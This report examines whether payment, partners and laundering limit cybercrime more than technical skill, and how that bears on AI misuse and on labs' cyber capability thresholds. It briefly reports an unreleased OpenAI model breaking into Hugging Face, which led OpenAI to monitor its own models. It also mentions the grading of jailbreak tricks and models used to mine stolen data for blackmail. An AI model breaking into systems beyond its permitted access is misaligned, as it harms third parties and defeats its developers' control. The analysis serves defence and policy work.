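# Non-technical bottlenecks and AI misuse: when extra offensive capability raises harm

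## How a criminal attack is put together

AI misuse is the deliberate use of artificial intelligence to do harm. In computer crime, the worry is that AI will improve the technical work of finding flaws in software, writing malicious programs, and composing messages that trick people into giving up a password. Criminals must also find victims who can pay, work with partners they have often never met, and turn what they steal into money they can spend. These needs are non-technical bottlenecks when they, rather than a lack of technical skill, limit how much crime takes place. Researchers disagree about how often that happens, and the answer affects how much harm a more capable AI system would add.

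### One ransom, from break-in to payout

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment for restoring them. Between July 2021 and November 2022, a group using ransomware called Yanluowang attacked a series of American businesses. The group bought its access from Aleksei Volkov, a Russian access broker who broke into company networks and sold entry to them, known as initial access, to other criminals.

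According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Indiana's *Petition to Enter Plea of Guilty and Plea Agreement* (2025), Volkov looked for companies with exploitable software or hardware and passed what he found to the group in return for a share of any ransom. In September 2021, the group attacked a business with an office in Philadelphia, which paid Bitcoin worth $500,000. On 31 December, 2.26 Bitcoin, then worth about $94,000 or roughly 19% of the ransom, arrived at an address that Volkov had sent to a partner over an encrypted chat the same day. The group split its ransoms through numerous cryptocurrency transfers, which hid the members' identities and the source of the money.

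After the break-in, the group still had a lot of work to do before it could collect a ransom. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian Citizen Sentenced to Prison for Hacking into U.S. Companies* (March 2026) describes how Volkov's partners installed the malware, encrypted the data and threatened to publish stolen files on a "leak" website. According to CyberScoop's *Russian national pleads guilty to breaking into networks for Yanluowang ransomware attacks*, victims also reported harassing phone calls to executives and floods of junk traffic aimed at their networks. Two of the seven businesses in the case paid. The group demanded at least $24 million and collected about $1.55 million.

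The victims lost far more than the criminals gained. Volkov agreed to pay $9.17 million in restitution, nearly six times the ransoms. The Philadelphia victim's share is about three times the ransom it had paid. An attack that earns nothing can still close a business for days. So a shortage at the payment stage reduces criminals' income directly but reduces harm only indirectly, by making the next attack less worthwhile.

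The published facts of the case follow the money only as far as Volkov's Bitcoin address, so they do not show whether he changed the coins into ordinary money or what he bought. The FBI traced the payments through the blockchain, Bitcoin's public ledger of transactions. Italian police arrested Volkov in Rome in January 2024, and an American court sentenced him to 81 months in prison. Even after receiving a ransom, a criminal may not be free to spend it. In the case of Rustam Gallyamov, the alleged leader of a group that spread malware called Qakbot, the U.S. Department of Justice seized cryptocurrency and went to court to forfeit more than $24 million.

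The table lists the jobs in an attack of this kind. One person may do several, and a group may pay outsiders to do any of them.

| Job | Work | What the job needs |
|---|---|---|
| Access broker | Finds a way into a company's network and hands it over | Unrepaired software flaws or stolen passwords; buyers who pay what they promised |
| Ransomware developer or administrator | Writes and maintains the encrypting program, runs the servers | Programming skill; people willing to use the program |
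| Intruder | Moves through the network, copies data, encrypts machines | A working foothold; time before the defenders notice |
| Negotiator or caller | Presses the victim and agrees a price | Fluent language; a victim with money and no good backups |
| Launderer | Hides the source of the ransom and converts it | Exchanges or intermediaries that neither freeze the funds nor identify the owner |

### Two ways to divide a crime into steps

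Security engineers usually describe an intrusion with the attack chain, an ordered list of its technical stages. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, set out the idea at the defence company Lockheed Martin. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, use the same seven stages to test AI models at Google DeepMind:

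1. Reconnaissance: the attacker studies the target's systems and staff.
2. Weaponization: the attacker prepares a malicious file or program.
3. Delivery: the file reaches the victim, for example as an email attachment.
4. Exploitation: a software flaw or a deceived employee lets the program run.
5. Installation: the attacker plants something that keeps the way in open.
6. Command and control: the attacker sets up a channel for steering the infected machines from outside.
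7. Actions on objectives: the attacker copies, destroys or encrypts the data.

Lockheed Martin's page, *Enhancing Cybersecurity with Cyber Kill Chain®*, presents these as the steps an adversary must complete to reach an objective. That is right for the attackers Hutchins and colleagues had in mind, well-resourced groups that run intrusion campaigns over several years to take sensitive economic and proprietary information. Those groups have what they want once they have copied the files. An extortionist who has completed all seven stages has encrypted the victim's machines but still has to get paid.

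Criminologists use a longer description, the crime script, which is a step-by-step account of a whole offence, including the preparation and what the offender does afterwards. Cornish, in *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention* (1994), took the idea from cognitive science, where a script is a person's stored knowledge of how a familiar routine unfolds. He recommended a template of nine scenes, running from preparation to exit. Borrion, Ekblom and colleagues (2026), in *From storytelling to scripting*, reproduce his example of a burglary, which has two acts. In the first, the burglar drives around a neighbourhood, picks a house and leaves. In the second, he comes back, waits nearby, and checks whether anyone is at home and whether neighbours could see him. He breaks in only in the sixth scene of the second act, and the remaining three scenes are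 collecting the goods, leaving the house and leaving the area.

The analyst decides where a script ends. Cornish's burglary script ends when the burglar drives off, although he still has a van of goods to sell. Some later writers add a tenth scene for the aftermath, and *Card-not-present fraud*, which applies scripts to purchases with stolen card details, lists disposing of the goods and evading the police among the steps that success usually requires. For ransomware, Matthijsse, van 't Hoff-de Goede and Leukfeldt (2023, summarised by The Hague University of Applied Sciences) built a script from 44 court documents and 10 interviews with experts. Their abstract (reprinted by the Dutch legal site Bijzonder Strafrecht) describes groups that outsource parts of the process and sometimes offer victims customer service. It also covers the cryptocurrency exchanges and mixers that help these groups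 launder the proceeds. Mixers pool many people's coins to obscure who owns which.

The choice between the two descriptions affects what an assessment of AI can find. Rodriguez and colleagues look for the stages that take attackers the most time, effort and knowledge, and ask whether a model reduces those demands. That is a sensible way to decide where a defender should step in, but a search confined to the seven stages misses any obstacle after the seventh. In the Yanluowang case, the group lost five of its seven victims at that point. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Analysing the evolution and activities of ransomware criminal groups* avoids the problem by combining crime scripts with cybersecurity frameworks.

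### Why criminals buy from one another

Volkov did not have to write ransomware, and his partners did not have to find their own way into every network. In this trade, called cybercrime-as-a-service, specialists sell or rent the parts of an attack to other criminals. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* (Thomas, Huang and colleagues, 2015) surveys how it grew. An early spammer had to collect the addresses, send the email, build the shop, stock the products, take the payments and answer the customers himself. By 2015, a dozen parties might split the work of one scam.

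Their example is a spammer who sells fake designer handbags on Twitter. He buys fake accounts from someone who registers them in bulk. That supplier pays for internet connections that evade blocking, workers who solve the puzzles meant to keep out automated sign-ups, and phone numbers that receive verification codes. Other suppliers provide the web address and the hosting. When a customer clicks, an affiliate programme takes the order, processes the card and arranges delivery from the manufacturer, and the spammer receives a cut of the sale.

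An affiliate is an independent criminal who brings in business for a programme that others run, in return for a share of the revenue. Thomas and colleagues explain that affiliates don't have to buy stock and can move to another programme if one collapses. The programme pays only for results, so it can sign up hundreds or thousands of affiliates at almost no risk, even if most of them sell nothing. Ransomware groups have adopted the same model, with affiliates carrying out the attacks. Evgenii Ptitsyn, who administered the sale and operation of the Phobos ransomware, pleaded guilty in one such case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian Ransomware Administrator Pleads Guilty to Wire Fraud Conspiracy* reports that Phobos affiliates hit more than 1,000 organisations and extorted over $39 million.

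Suppliers with many customers lose little when one ransomware brand disappears. In its indictment of Gallyamov, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that his group's access led to infections with eight brands of ransomware, among them Conti, REvil and Black Basta, and that the group took a portion of the ransoms. Volkov sold access both for flat fees and for a share of the ransom. In July 2023 he sold an employee's login to an American company's network for a flat $1,000, after sending the buyer a screenshot to prove that it worked. A share can be worth nearly a hundred times as much, as the Philadelphia payment was, but the broker then bears the risk that the victim refuses to pay.

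Thomas and colleagues sort the trade's activities by their place in the flow of money. Profit centres bring in money from victims through activities such as extortion, fraud and the sale of counterfeit goods. Cost centres, also called support centres, supply the profit centres with hacked computers, stolen passwords, fake accounts and labour. Cash-out turns the takings into money the criminal can safely spend. In ransomware, that means laundering cryptocurrency. In theft from bank accounts, it has often meant using money mules, people whose accounts turn a traceable, reversible transfer into an untraceable, irreversible one. In the Yanluowang case, the extortion was the profit centre, Volkov's break-ins were a cost centre, and the chain of transfers was the start of the cash-out.

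Cost centres get their income from profit centres. Someone who solves sign-up puzzles for spammers has no customers unless a victim eventually pays. Cheaper supplies therefore do not by themselves bring new money into the trade, though they may let more people afford to try. Thomas and colleagues left open whether most criminals had taken to buying in this way, and they note that researchers mainly see criminals who advertise on forums. Researchers largely miss cautious criminals and groups that do everything in-house.

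### Capability, uplift and bottlenecks

Capability here means what an attacker can do technically, such as finding flaws, writing malware or composing a convincing message. Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than the same attacker would without it. A model that writes excellent malware therefore gives no uplift to someone who could already rent equally good malware for a small fee.

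Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, distinguish three kinds. Volume uplift means more attacks. Efficacy uplift means a higher chance that each attack succeeds. Target uplift means that attackers can take on larger, richer or better defended victims. The three map onto the four quantities from which Murray and colleagues estimate expected yearly damage. In simplified form:

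expected harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 10 groups each make 20 attempts a year, one attempt in 20 succeeds, and each success does $1 million of damage. The expected harm is $10 million a year. If AI doubles the number of attempts and nothing else changes, expected harm rises to $20 million. Doubling the chance of success has the same effect, and doubling both raises expected harm to $40 million.

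Suppose nothing else changes, and each group has one negotiator who can handle only one victim a year. The extra break-ins will damage more companies but bring in hardly any more ransom, and the groups may soon stop making them. The negotiator is then a bottleneck, the stage or resource that limits the whole operation. Two tests identify a bottleneck. The attacker must have few alternatives, and replacing what was lost must take a lot of money or time. A blocked web address fails both tests, since a spammer can register another within minutes. A bank that knowingly processes payments for counterfeit goods may pass both, which is why researchers who study spam have applied the tests to banks.

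Leontiadis and Hutchings (2015), in *Scripting the crime commission process in the illicit online prescription drug trade*, use a closely related idea, the "structural chokepoint", for components that are limited in number and critical to profit. They wanted to find where police and companies could do the most damage to illegal pharmacies. Chokepoints also matter for judging AI, because a tool that widens one could raise the output of the whole business, while a tool that improves a stage with spare capacity may change very little.

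AI developers mostly watch what their models can do. Their safety policies rest on capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which the developer commits to adding safeguards. Murray and colleagues argue that ability is an imperfect proxy for risk, because harm also depends on who the attackers are, whom they target and what happens during the attack.

The strongest models of late 2026 can find serious flaws in widely used software and complete long programming tasks with little supervision. If a lack of technical capability was what limited computer crime, these models should lead to more attacks and worse ones. If criminals were instead short of something else, such as reliable partners, victims who pay or a safe way to cash out, much of the extra capability will be wasted unless AI also supplies what was missing. The question is which stages limit a criminal operation, and when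 better technical tools increase the harm it does.

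## The view that capability is not what holds attackers back

Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl argue that criminals change how they work when they stop making money, and rarely because of new technology alone. Their commentary *Beyond the Hype* (2026), written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, disputes security marketers' predictions of an AI revolution in cybercrime, in which amateurs join in and autonomous ransomware overwhelms defenders.

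Lyne and MacColl argue that so many organisations are badly protected that attackers have a practically unlimited supply of victims. A group whose phishing emails still fool people has no reason to stop sending them. A new method takes time to develop, may fail, and adds little if the old one is still profitable. Most groups therefore copy what already works. They innovate when a change will clearly raise profits, or when they need to recover profits lost to something such as better defences.

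### How ransomware grew

Ransomware became a large criminal business in the late 2010s, using techniques that had been common for nearly a decade in banking malware, programs that steal from online bank accounts. Lyne and MacColl attribute its rise to six changes:

1. Gangs turned from individuals to organisations, which could afford larger ransoms.
2. People began running the attacks by hand, choosing what data to steal and how much to demand from each victim.
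3. Criminals specialised in particular jobs, which made them more productive and turned technical abilities into goods for sale.
4. Some groups organised themselves like companies, which let them grow.
5. Cryptocurrency gave them a cheap and reliable way to collect.
6. Groups built brands, which made them notorious and also helped victims trust them in negotiations.

None of these was a new way of breaking into a computer. The first, fourth and sixth are commercial. Cryptocurrency is a technology, but it helps criminals collect ransoms rather than get into networks. Running an attack by hand takes skilled people, but they could use skills that intruders already had.

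Specialisation fits this view less well than the other items on the list. People who could not write ransomware could rent it, so technical capability did reach more criminals in these years. The National Crime Agency (NCA), which leads Britain's fight against organised crime, says that ransomware-as-a-service and easy-to-use tools lowered the barriers to entry. The history is therefore good evidence that ransomware did not need new techniques. It is weaker evidence that wider access to existing techniques made no difference, and wider access is much of what AI offers.

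The timing fits the claim about falling returns better. *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem* (2023), by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and National Crime Agency, traces the modern business to CryptoLocker in 2013. The gang behind it combined strong encryption with cryptocurrency payments, and had a viable business when other ways of making money failed. After 2018, companies got better at preparing for attacks, and criminals began stealing data as well as encrypting it, so they could threaten to publish it. Collier and Clayton's *A “sophisticated attack”?* (2022) describes data theft as a response to backups, since a company that can restore its files has less reason to pay for a decryption key. The paper classes it as a change in how criminals organise an existing crime.

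Lyne and MacColl do not measure how much each of the six causes contributed. The success of old techniques also cannot show how much more the gangs would have earned with better ones.

### Cybercrime as a small business

*Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021) gives a fuller account of the idea that online criminals behave like people running small firms. It treats cybercrime as entrepreneurship and proposes a six-part framework for explaining why some crimes grow and others stay small. The framework can be applied to a fraud that Collier and Clayton describe.

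In April 2020, a 17-year-old schoolboy in Lincolnshire set up a website that impersonated Love2shop, a British seller of gift vouchers. He bought Google adverts that placed his site above the real one, took £6,000 and closed the site after a week. Customers complained, and police arrested him in August. They found details of 12,000 credit cards on his computer and 197 PayPal accounts that had received a total of £323,000. The table sorts the case into the six parts. Collier and Clayton do not sort it this way, and the saturation row is a guess.

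| Part of the framework | Meaning | In the voucher fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | What must exist before anyone can commit the crime | Shops sell vouchers online, and anyone can buy a search advert |
| Barriers to entry | The skills or resources a beginner needs | Low, since impersonating a website is fairly easy |
| Paths to scale | Ways to grow beyond a first attempt | More adverts and more shops to impersonate |
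| Bottlenecks | Whatever slows that growth | Receiving money without alerting the payment company, hence 197 accounts averaging about £1,640 each |
| Weak defenders | Why the people who could stop the crime fail to | Customers complained only after they had lost money |
| Saturation | The limits that end growth | A finite number of voucher buyers, and rivals bidding for the same adverts |

An AI model that built a more convincing website would have saved the boy a little work at a stage he had already managed, but one that could open and run hundreds of payment accounts unnoticed would have helped him far more. So the framework does not imply that AI is harmless. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, think that the obstacle to growth in many cybercrime businesses is automating dull work such as administration, cashing out and dealing with customers.

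The same approach helps explain why criminals do so little research. On Light Blue Touchpaper, a security research blog, the framework's creators point out that a malware gang cannot raise venture capital or sell shares, so it has to pay for new products out of its own takings, like "a tech startup with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". Such a gang cannot easily spend a year on a technique that may not work. Hughes and colleagues add that new kinds of software flaw rarely come from the criminal underground. Academics, security companies and government agencies find most of them, and criminals then adapt the results. Criminals who want to use AI are likewise adapting products that others built, with little disruption so far on the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied.

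### Who gains from the word "sophisticated"

The police told the press that the voucher scheme was "a sophisticated cyber fraud", and the judge agreed. Collier and Clayton consider it a run-of-the-mill crime, and they think nearly everyone involved in such cases has a reason to exaggerate.

Many groups benefit when attackers seem highly skilled. Criminals want their peers to admire them. Customers and regulators may forgive a company's defences if the attacker who took its data seems exceptionally skilled, and its IT department can use the same story to ask for a bigger budget. Police can explain why they have not caught anyone, or take more credit when they have. Security firms sell products against advanced threats, and researchers build careers on talks about exotic attacks.

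In 2015, teenagers stole customer details from the British internet provider TalkTalk using SQL injection, which means slipping database commands into the input of a website. The method was older than the teenagers, but TalkTalk blamed "very smart" criminals whose attacks were becoming ever more sophisticated. The regulator later fined the company £400,000 for failing to take the most basic security measures. Before the 2019 election, the Labour Party was hit by a kind of attack that anyone could buy for a few pounds. The party had chosen the cheapest level of protection, but an official described "large-scale and sophisticated attacks" on its platforms.

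Collier and Clayton put some of this down to inexperience as well as cynicism. Many people who comment on cybercrime have seen little of it, and common techniques look like magic to them. Collier and Clayton accept that some attacks are brilliant, such as Stuxnet, the malicious program that disrupted Iran's nuclear programme. But they argue that entrepreneurs do most of the direct harm, using tools that others made and without needing to understand how those tools work.

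This is a reason to discount claims about AI-powered crime when they come from companies that sell protection against it, though it does not make the claims false. Collier and Clayton also point out that once one skilled person has built a tool or published the code for an attack, everyone else can use it. Their example is Mirai, malware whose source code appeared on a hacking forum. This can support either side. If good tools already circulate this way, a chatbot gives beginners little uplift. But if one skilled criminal uses AI to build something better, that too can spread to thousands of people who could never have made it.

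### After the break-in

Lyne and MacColl expect little change in ransomware from AI models that are good at finding software flaws, such as Anthropic's Mythos, because they think the gangs already have enough ways into victims' systems. They note signs that one group, Cl0p, struggled to handle the number of victims when a flaw in the MOVEit software gave it more than a thousand at once.

Lyne and MacColl expect AI to make its first real difference in how ransomware groups use stolen data. These groups routinely copy entire databases with automated scripts and end up with huge, disordered collections. They lack the staff, the knowledge and often the English to find the valuable documents, but a language model can read everything. Lyne and MacColl cite a report by the security company GuidePoint on a group called FulcrumSec, which used a model to search a victim's files for leverage and then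 used the results in the negotiation. If this raises payments, they think specialists may start selling it as a service.

AI could also help criminals make money from old thefts. When the NCA disrupted the LockBit ransomware group in 2024, it found that the group had kept the data of victims who had paid. In March 2026, a criminal marketplace called Leak Bazaar opened to make money from data taken in ransomware attacks. A model that could sort old stolen data would let criminals profit from it without new break-ins. Lyne and MacColl see some early evidence of both uses but no widespread adoption.

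*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the sorting, at least, works. Carlini and colleagues ran language models over the Enron emails, half a million messages from 150 employees of the collapsed American energy company. A conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70% of its results were correct. A language model found over 600, with more than 95% of its results correct. It also found material for blackmail, including an executive's affair with a colleague, with no human help. Scanning the whole collection cost $1.50 with the conventional tool and $60 to $100 with the cheapest models. Carlini and colleagues calculated that the extra cost was worth paying if a single password was worth more than $0.40, assuming that someone removes the false results for free.

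This evidence cannot settle the wider argument, because people who expect AI to transform ransomware make the same prediction. Bob McArdle, who directs cybercrime research at the security firm TrendAI, told a conference in November 2026 that ransomware had been "pretty stagnant and boring" for years. According to *AI Set to Revolutionize Ransomware Following “Stagnant” Few Years* (Coker, 2026), he too expects AI to help gangs pick out valuable data and sell it. But he also expects AI to make break-ins so easy that the access that brokers sell loses value and the number of ransomware groups grows. The two sides disagree about access. If access becomes much cheaper and the number of victims barely changes, Lyne and MacColl are right about what limits the business.

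This view affects which policies make sense. Lyne and MacColl want policymakers to set aside speculative visions of AI crime and look for where AI is making existing criminal business easier. Collier and Clayton criticise programmes that steer young offenders towards careers in computer security, since few of them have the skills or the interest. They would concentrate these efforts on the much smaller number of people who build tools and run infrastructure. They also doubt the value of arresting the heads of criminal businesses, because other people do the skilled work. In the few studies available, losing the people who maintain the infrastructure did these businesses substantial damage. The NCSC and NCA recommend basic protection, such as prompt software updates and a second login check besides the password, which they think would interrupt most ransomware attacks.

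### When advanced techniques get cheaper

All of this evidence comes from criminals who had to pay human prices for technical work, and AI changes those prices. Carlini and colleagues put the point in a simple model:

value of an attack = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and building the attack

Suppose an attack on a little-used program would reach 1,000 victims worth $10 each. If the attack costs $30,000 to develop, the attacker would lose $20,000, so he leaves the program alone. If AI cuts the cost to $2,000, he would make $8,000, and the attack becomes worthwhile even if he is no more willing to take risks. Carlini and colleagues explain generic ransom demands in the same way, since studying each victim used to take too much human labour. On this account, criminals stuck to simple methods because the alternatives were less profitable, and their behaviour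 could change quickly if the alternatives became more profitable.

The NCSC and NCA white paper partly supports this reply. It gives two reasons why criminals do not need to develop their own zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws unknown to the software's maker. Developing them is expensive, and many devices are not patched against flaws that are already public. AI removes only the first reason. A gang with plenty of unpatched machines to attack gains little from a cheaper zero-day, except against victims who do patch. Those are often the better defended organisations, so cheap advanced techniques could bring target uplift even if the total number of attacks hardly rose.

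Some criminals already seem to find the new price attractive. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (George Balston, 2026) cites a May 2026 Google report on criminals preparing a mass attack with a zero-day exploit. Google was highly confident that the exploit was developed with AI. One planned campaign does not show that the practice is common, but it is the kind of investment that the ice-cream stall analogy was supposed to rule out.

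Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, accepts that AI has not invented new ways to attack, but he still expects much more harm. He blames weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for too long, which he says attackers can now find and exploit on a once unimaginable scale (Poireault, 2026, *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*). His argument does not depend on criminals being sophisticated, so evidence that most attacks are simple does not counter it. Countering it would take evidence that criminals already have more victims than they can handle.

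Hughes and colleagues doubt that we can learn much from laboratory results about what criminals will adopt. A new tool may cost more to use than an old script that already fits the business, and many experiments fail before they make money. Lyne and MacColl expect wide use of AI agents only if existing methods become much less profitable. Better defences could bring that about, because if companies repair the old flaws, criminals will have a reason to pay for new ones, which AI will have made cheaper.

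## The view that capability does hold attackers back

AI developers write their safety rules on the assumption that the most damaging attacks are uncommon because they take skills and time that few attackers have, so a model that supplied both could let many more people carry them out. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, says that all its member firms have published safety frameworks that name advanced cyber threats as a key risk.

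### Capability thresholds

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with similar policies.

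Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets two thresholds for hacking capability, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, either by automating whole attacks on reasonably well defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. OpenAI later described such models as able to write working zero-day exploits against well defended systems, or to give real help with complex, stealthy intrusions. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit flaws in many hardened systems with no human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a goal.

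OpenAI does not release a model it rates High until it has reduced the risks enough. A model rated Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company could not rule out the Critical level in August after testing Astra, a model then in development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by requiring its strictest security for work with Astra and monitoring the model whenever it used tools. Many training and testing jobs stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to safer environments. The monitoring alone used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covered.

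OpenAI responded this way partly because another of its unreleased models had recently broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The company was therefore guarding against its own systems as well as against criminals who might use them. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was also rewriting the framework in August.

Anthropic no longer works this way. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and for automated research, but none for hacking. Anthropic instead assesses hacking ability under its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to meet a Californian law and which sorts models into tiers. The company now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry,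 which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

Anthropic's limits on what users can do are more specific. When it made Claude Fable 5 available again worldwide, Anthropic described the classifiers it had launched with the model, which are AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. They are meant to block data theft, exploit writing, and work on ransomware and other malware. They are also meant to stop the model from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find. If other models can find a flaw, Anthropic would rather let defenders use Fable to find and fix it.

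Anthropic applies the same test of uplift when it grades ways of getting round its safeguards. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A trick that made a model reveal the flaw before anyone else could find it would have been dangerous, but the same trick scores zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Under version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model reaches the cyber level if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. Rodriguez and colleagues explain that the company responds to dangerous abilities with safeguards such as safety training, misuse filters and response procedures, and then tests how well they work.

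OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, defines the risk from these abilities partly as lowering the barriers to entry for malicious people and partly as increasing the impact they can achieve. In this report's terms, lower barriers would show up mainly as volume uplift and greater impact mainly as target uplift.

### The cost-collapse argument

Rodriguez and colleagues give a fuller argument, which they call cost collapse, for why such abilities should matter. Some stages of an attack have always been slow and expensive. Finding an unknown flaw, for example, can take an expert months. This expense has limited complex attacks to well-funded groups. If AI does much of the work, the price falls, so people who could never have afforded such an attack can try one, and those who already could can attack more often.

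They propose to track this the way statisticians track inflation. A price index follows the cost of a basket of ordinary goods, and theirs would follow the cost of a basket of typical attacks as models improve. They built it in four steps.

They began with more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued, along with records of real breaches. From these they chose seven types of attack:

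- phishing, which uses deceptive messages to trick people;
- malware, including ransomware;
- denial of service, which floods a website or network with traffic;
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications between two parties;
- SQL injection, the method used against TalkTalk;
- zero-day attacks;
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages that other people visit.

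They then looked for the costly stages of each type, designed tests around those stages, and planned to combine the results into a score for how much a model reduces an attacker's costs.

To check which stages were costly, Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten offensive security experts at Google to study thirteen famous attacks since 2010, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the Equifax breach. For each stage, the experts estimated how many days and how much money a typical Google security expert would need to repeat the attack without AI. The researchers converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year and called a stage a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

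| Stage | Average share of the cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 36% | 9 |
| Reconnaissance | 19% | 7 |
| Actions on objectives | 18% | 5 |
| Exploitation | 10% | 4 |
| Delivery | 8% | 4 |
| Command and control | 6% | 3 |
| Installation | 3% | 2 |

These figures support part of the argument. Preparing the malicious program and studying the target make up more than half the cost, and both are mostly skilled desk work, which AI models do well. But if AI made both free, the average attack would still cost about 45% of what it did before. The cost would collapse only with savings at several other stages too.

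The estimates also assume that attackers do all the work themselves. Weaponization cost about $207,000 on average, but many criminals rent their malware, and Volkov sold a working login to a company's network for $1,000. AI would save criminals who rent or buy only the difference between its cost and the market price, which may be small. The figures are a better fit for groups that build their own tools, and much of the evidence concerns such groups. The data on misuse of Gemini, Google's AI model, came from established hacking groups, usually working for governments, in more than 20 countries.

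Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early 2025 model, on 50 private hacking challenges, in which it had to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. It solved 11: 6 of the 10 easiest, 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones. It did best at avoiding detection, with 40% success, and worst at exploiting flaws, with about 6%. It often got the syntax of a command wrong or kept trying small variations of an approach that had failed. Rodriguez and colleagues judged that it could make attackers faster but not give them breakthrough abilities.

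That judgement is now out of date. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's score on similar challenges rose from 27% to 76% between August and November 2025. Nine months later, the company could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. The method is still useful, because researchers with access to the private challenges can repeat the tests on a newer model.

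### Two meanings of "bottleneck"

Rodriguez and colleagues use "bottleneck" to mean an expensive technical stage, while the spam researchers on the other side of this debate use it to mean something that is hard to replace. For anyone who can rent good malware, weaponization is an expensive technical stage but is not hard to replace.

Rodriguez and colleagues also chose attack types partly because AI seemed likely to help with them, and focused on stages that had depended on human ingenuity, time or special skills. A search designed this way will find technical bottlenecks, but it cannot show that they matter more than other kinds.

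Payment and laundering do not appear among the bottlenecks for any of the seven types. The closest entries are hiding the source of a denial-of-service attack and choosing the best targets for a zero-day. The list has nothing about receiving money from fraud, although the recorded uses of AI include writing more persuasive messages for business email compromise, in which the attacker often poses as a manager or supplier to get a company to send money.

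Anthropic's cyber classifiers have a similar gap. The company treats payment networks as sensitive systems that an attacker might break into, but the classifiers don't cover scams without malware, "general financial or crypto crimes" or the theft of cryptocurrency wallets. Separate classifiers block some of these topics, so Fable may still refuse to help a launderer. But a model that was very good at laundering money would look no more dangerous on a test of hacking ability.

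The omission makes more sense given the attacks that Rodriguez and colleagues studied. At least seven of the thirteen, including Stuxnet, the attack on Ukraine's power grid and four espionage operations, came from attackers who had no payout to collect. An attacker who wants to cause a blackout, for example, has achieved that goal once the power goes out.

### Companies that attackers have had no time for

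Cheaper attacks could also endanger companies that are easy to break into. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) calls them trailing-edge organisations. They rely on old software, have few security staff and install updates late. In a British government survey, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used a second login check, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. Most trailing-edge organisations still avoid serious damage, so their managers see little reason to spend more, and for now they may be right.

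Murphy and Stone think these companies escape because skilled attackers are few and their time is valuable. Until recently, people had to choose the target, get in, move through an unfamiliar network and sort through what they found. Conti, a ransomware gang, advertised jobs that required considerable knowledge and training, which suggests it could have attacked more companies with more staff. Turning a flaw into a working exploit took specialists about three weeks on average. Many people with these skills can earn a good living legally, and fear of arrest deters others.

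Murphy and Stone agree with Lyne and MacColl that there are far more vulnerable companies than criminals can attack. The two pairs disagree about what limits the number of attacks. If the limit is skilled intruders' time, AI can supply more of it, and companies that were not worth attacking before become targets. If the limit is something that comes after the break-in, extra capacity to break in will be of little use.

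Suppose an attack on a small company brings in $2,000 on average but takes $5,000 of a skilled person's time, so nobody attacks. If AI cuts the cost of the break-in to $500, the attack makes a profit of $1,500. But if negotiating with the victim and laundering the money cost another $3,000, the attack still loses money, and a better hacking tool would not make it profitable. Murphy and Stone include sorting stolen data among the tasks that limit attackers, but they do not discuss laundering.

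They expect that criminals will hand over more of the work to AI agents, that AI will let people without technical training launch attacks, and that investigators will find it harder to identify the culprits. Investigators often recognise a group by its reused code, its working hours or the way it names its files, and an AI agent that writes new tools and works around the clock may leave fewer of these clues. But this would help an extortionist less than it would help a spy, because investigators can also trace an extortionist's payments. The FBI did this through the blockchain in the Yanluowang case, and new malware would not have hidden the payments.

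AI also shortens the time that slow companies have to protect themselves. Publishing a software fix reveals that a flaw exists, and attackers used to need time or a published example to turn that information into an attack. While building a test for AI models, one of the paper's two authors exploited several serious flaws within hours using the flaws' public descriptions, the software's code history and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now an old model.

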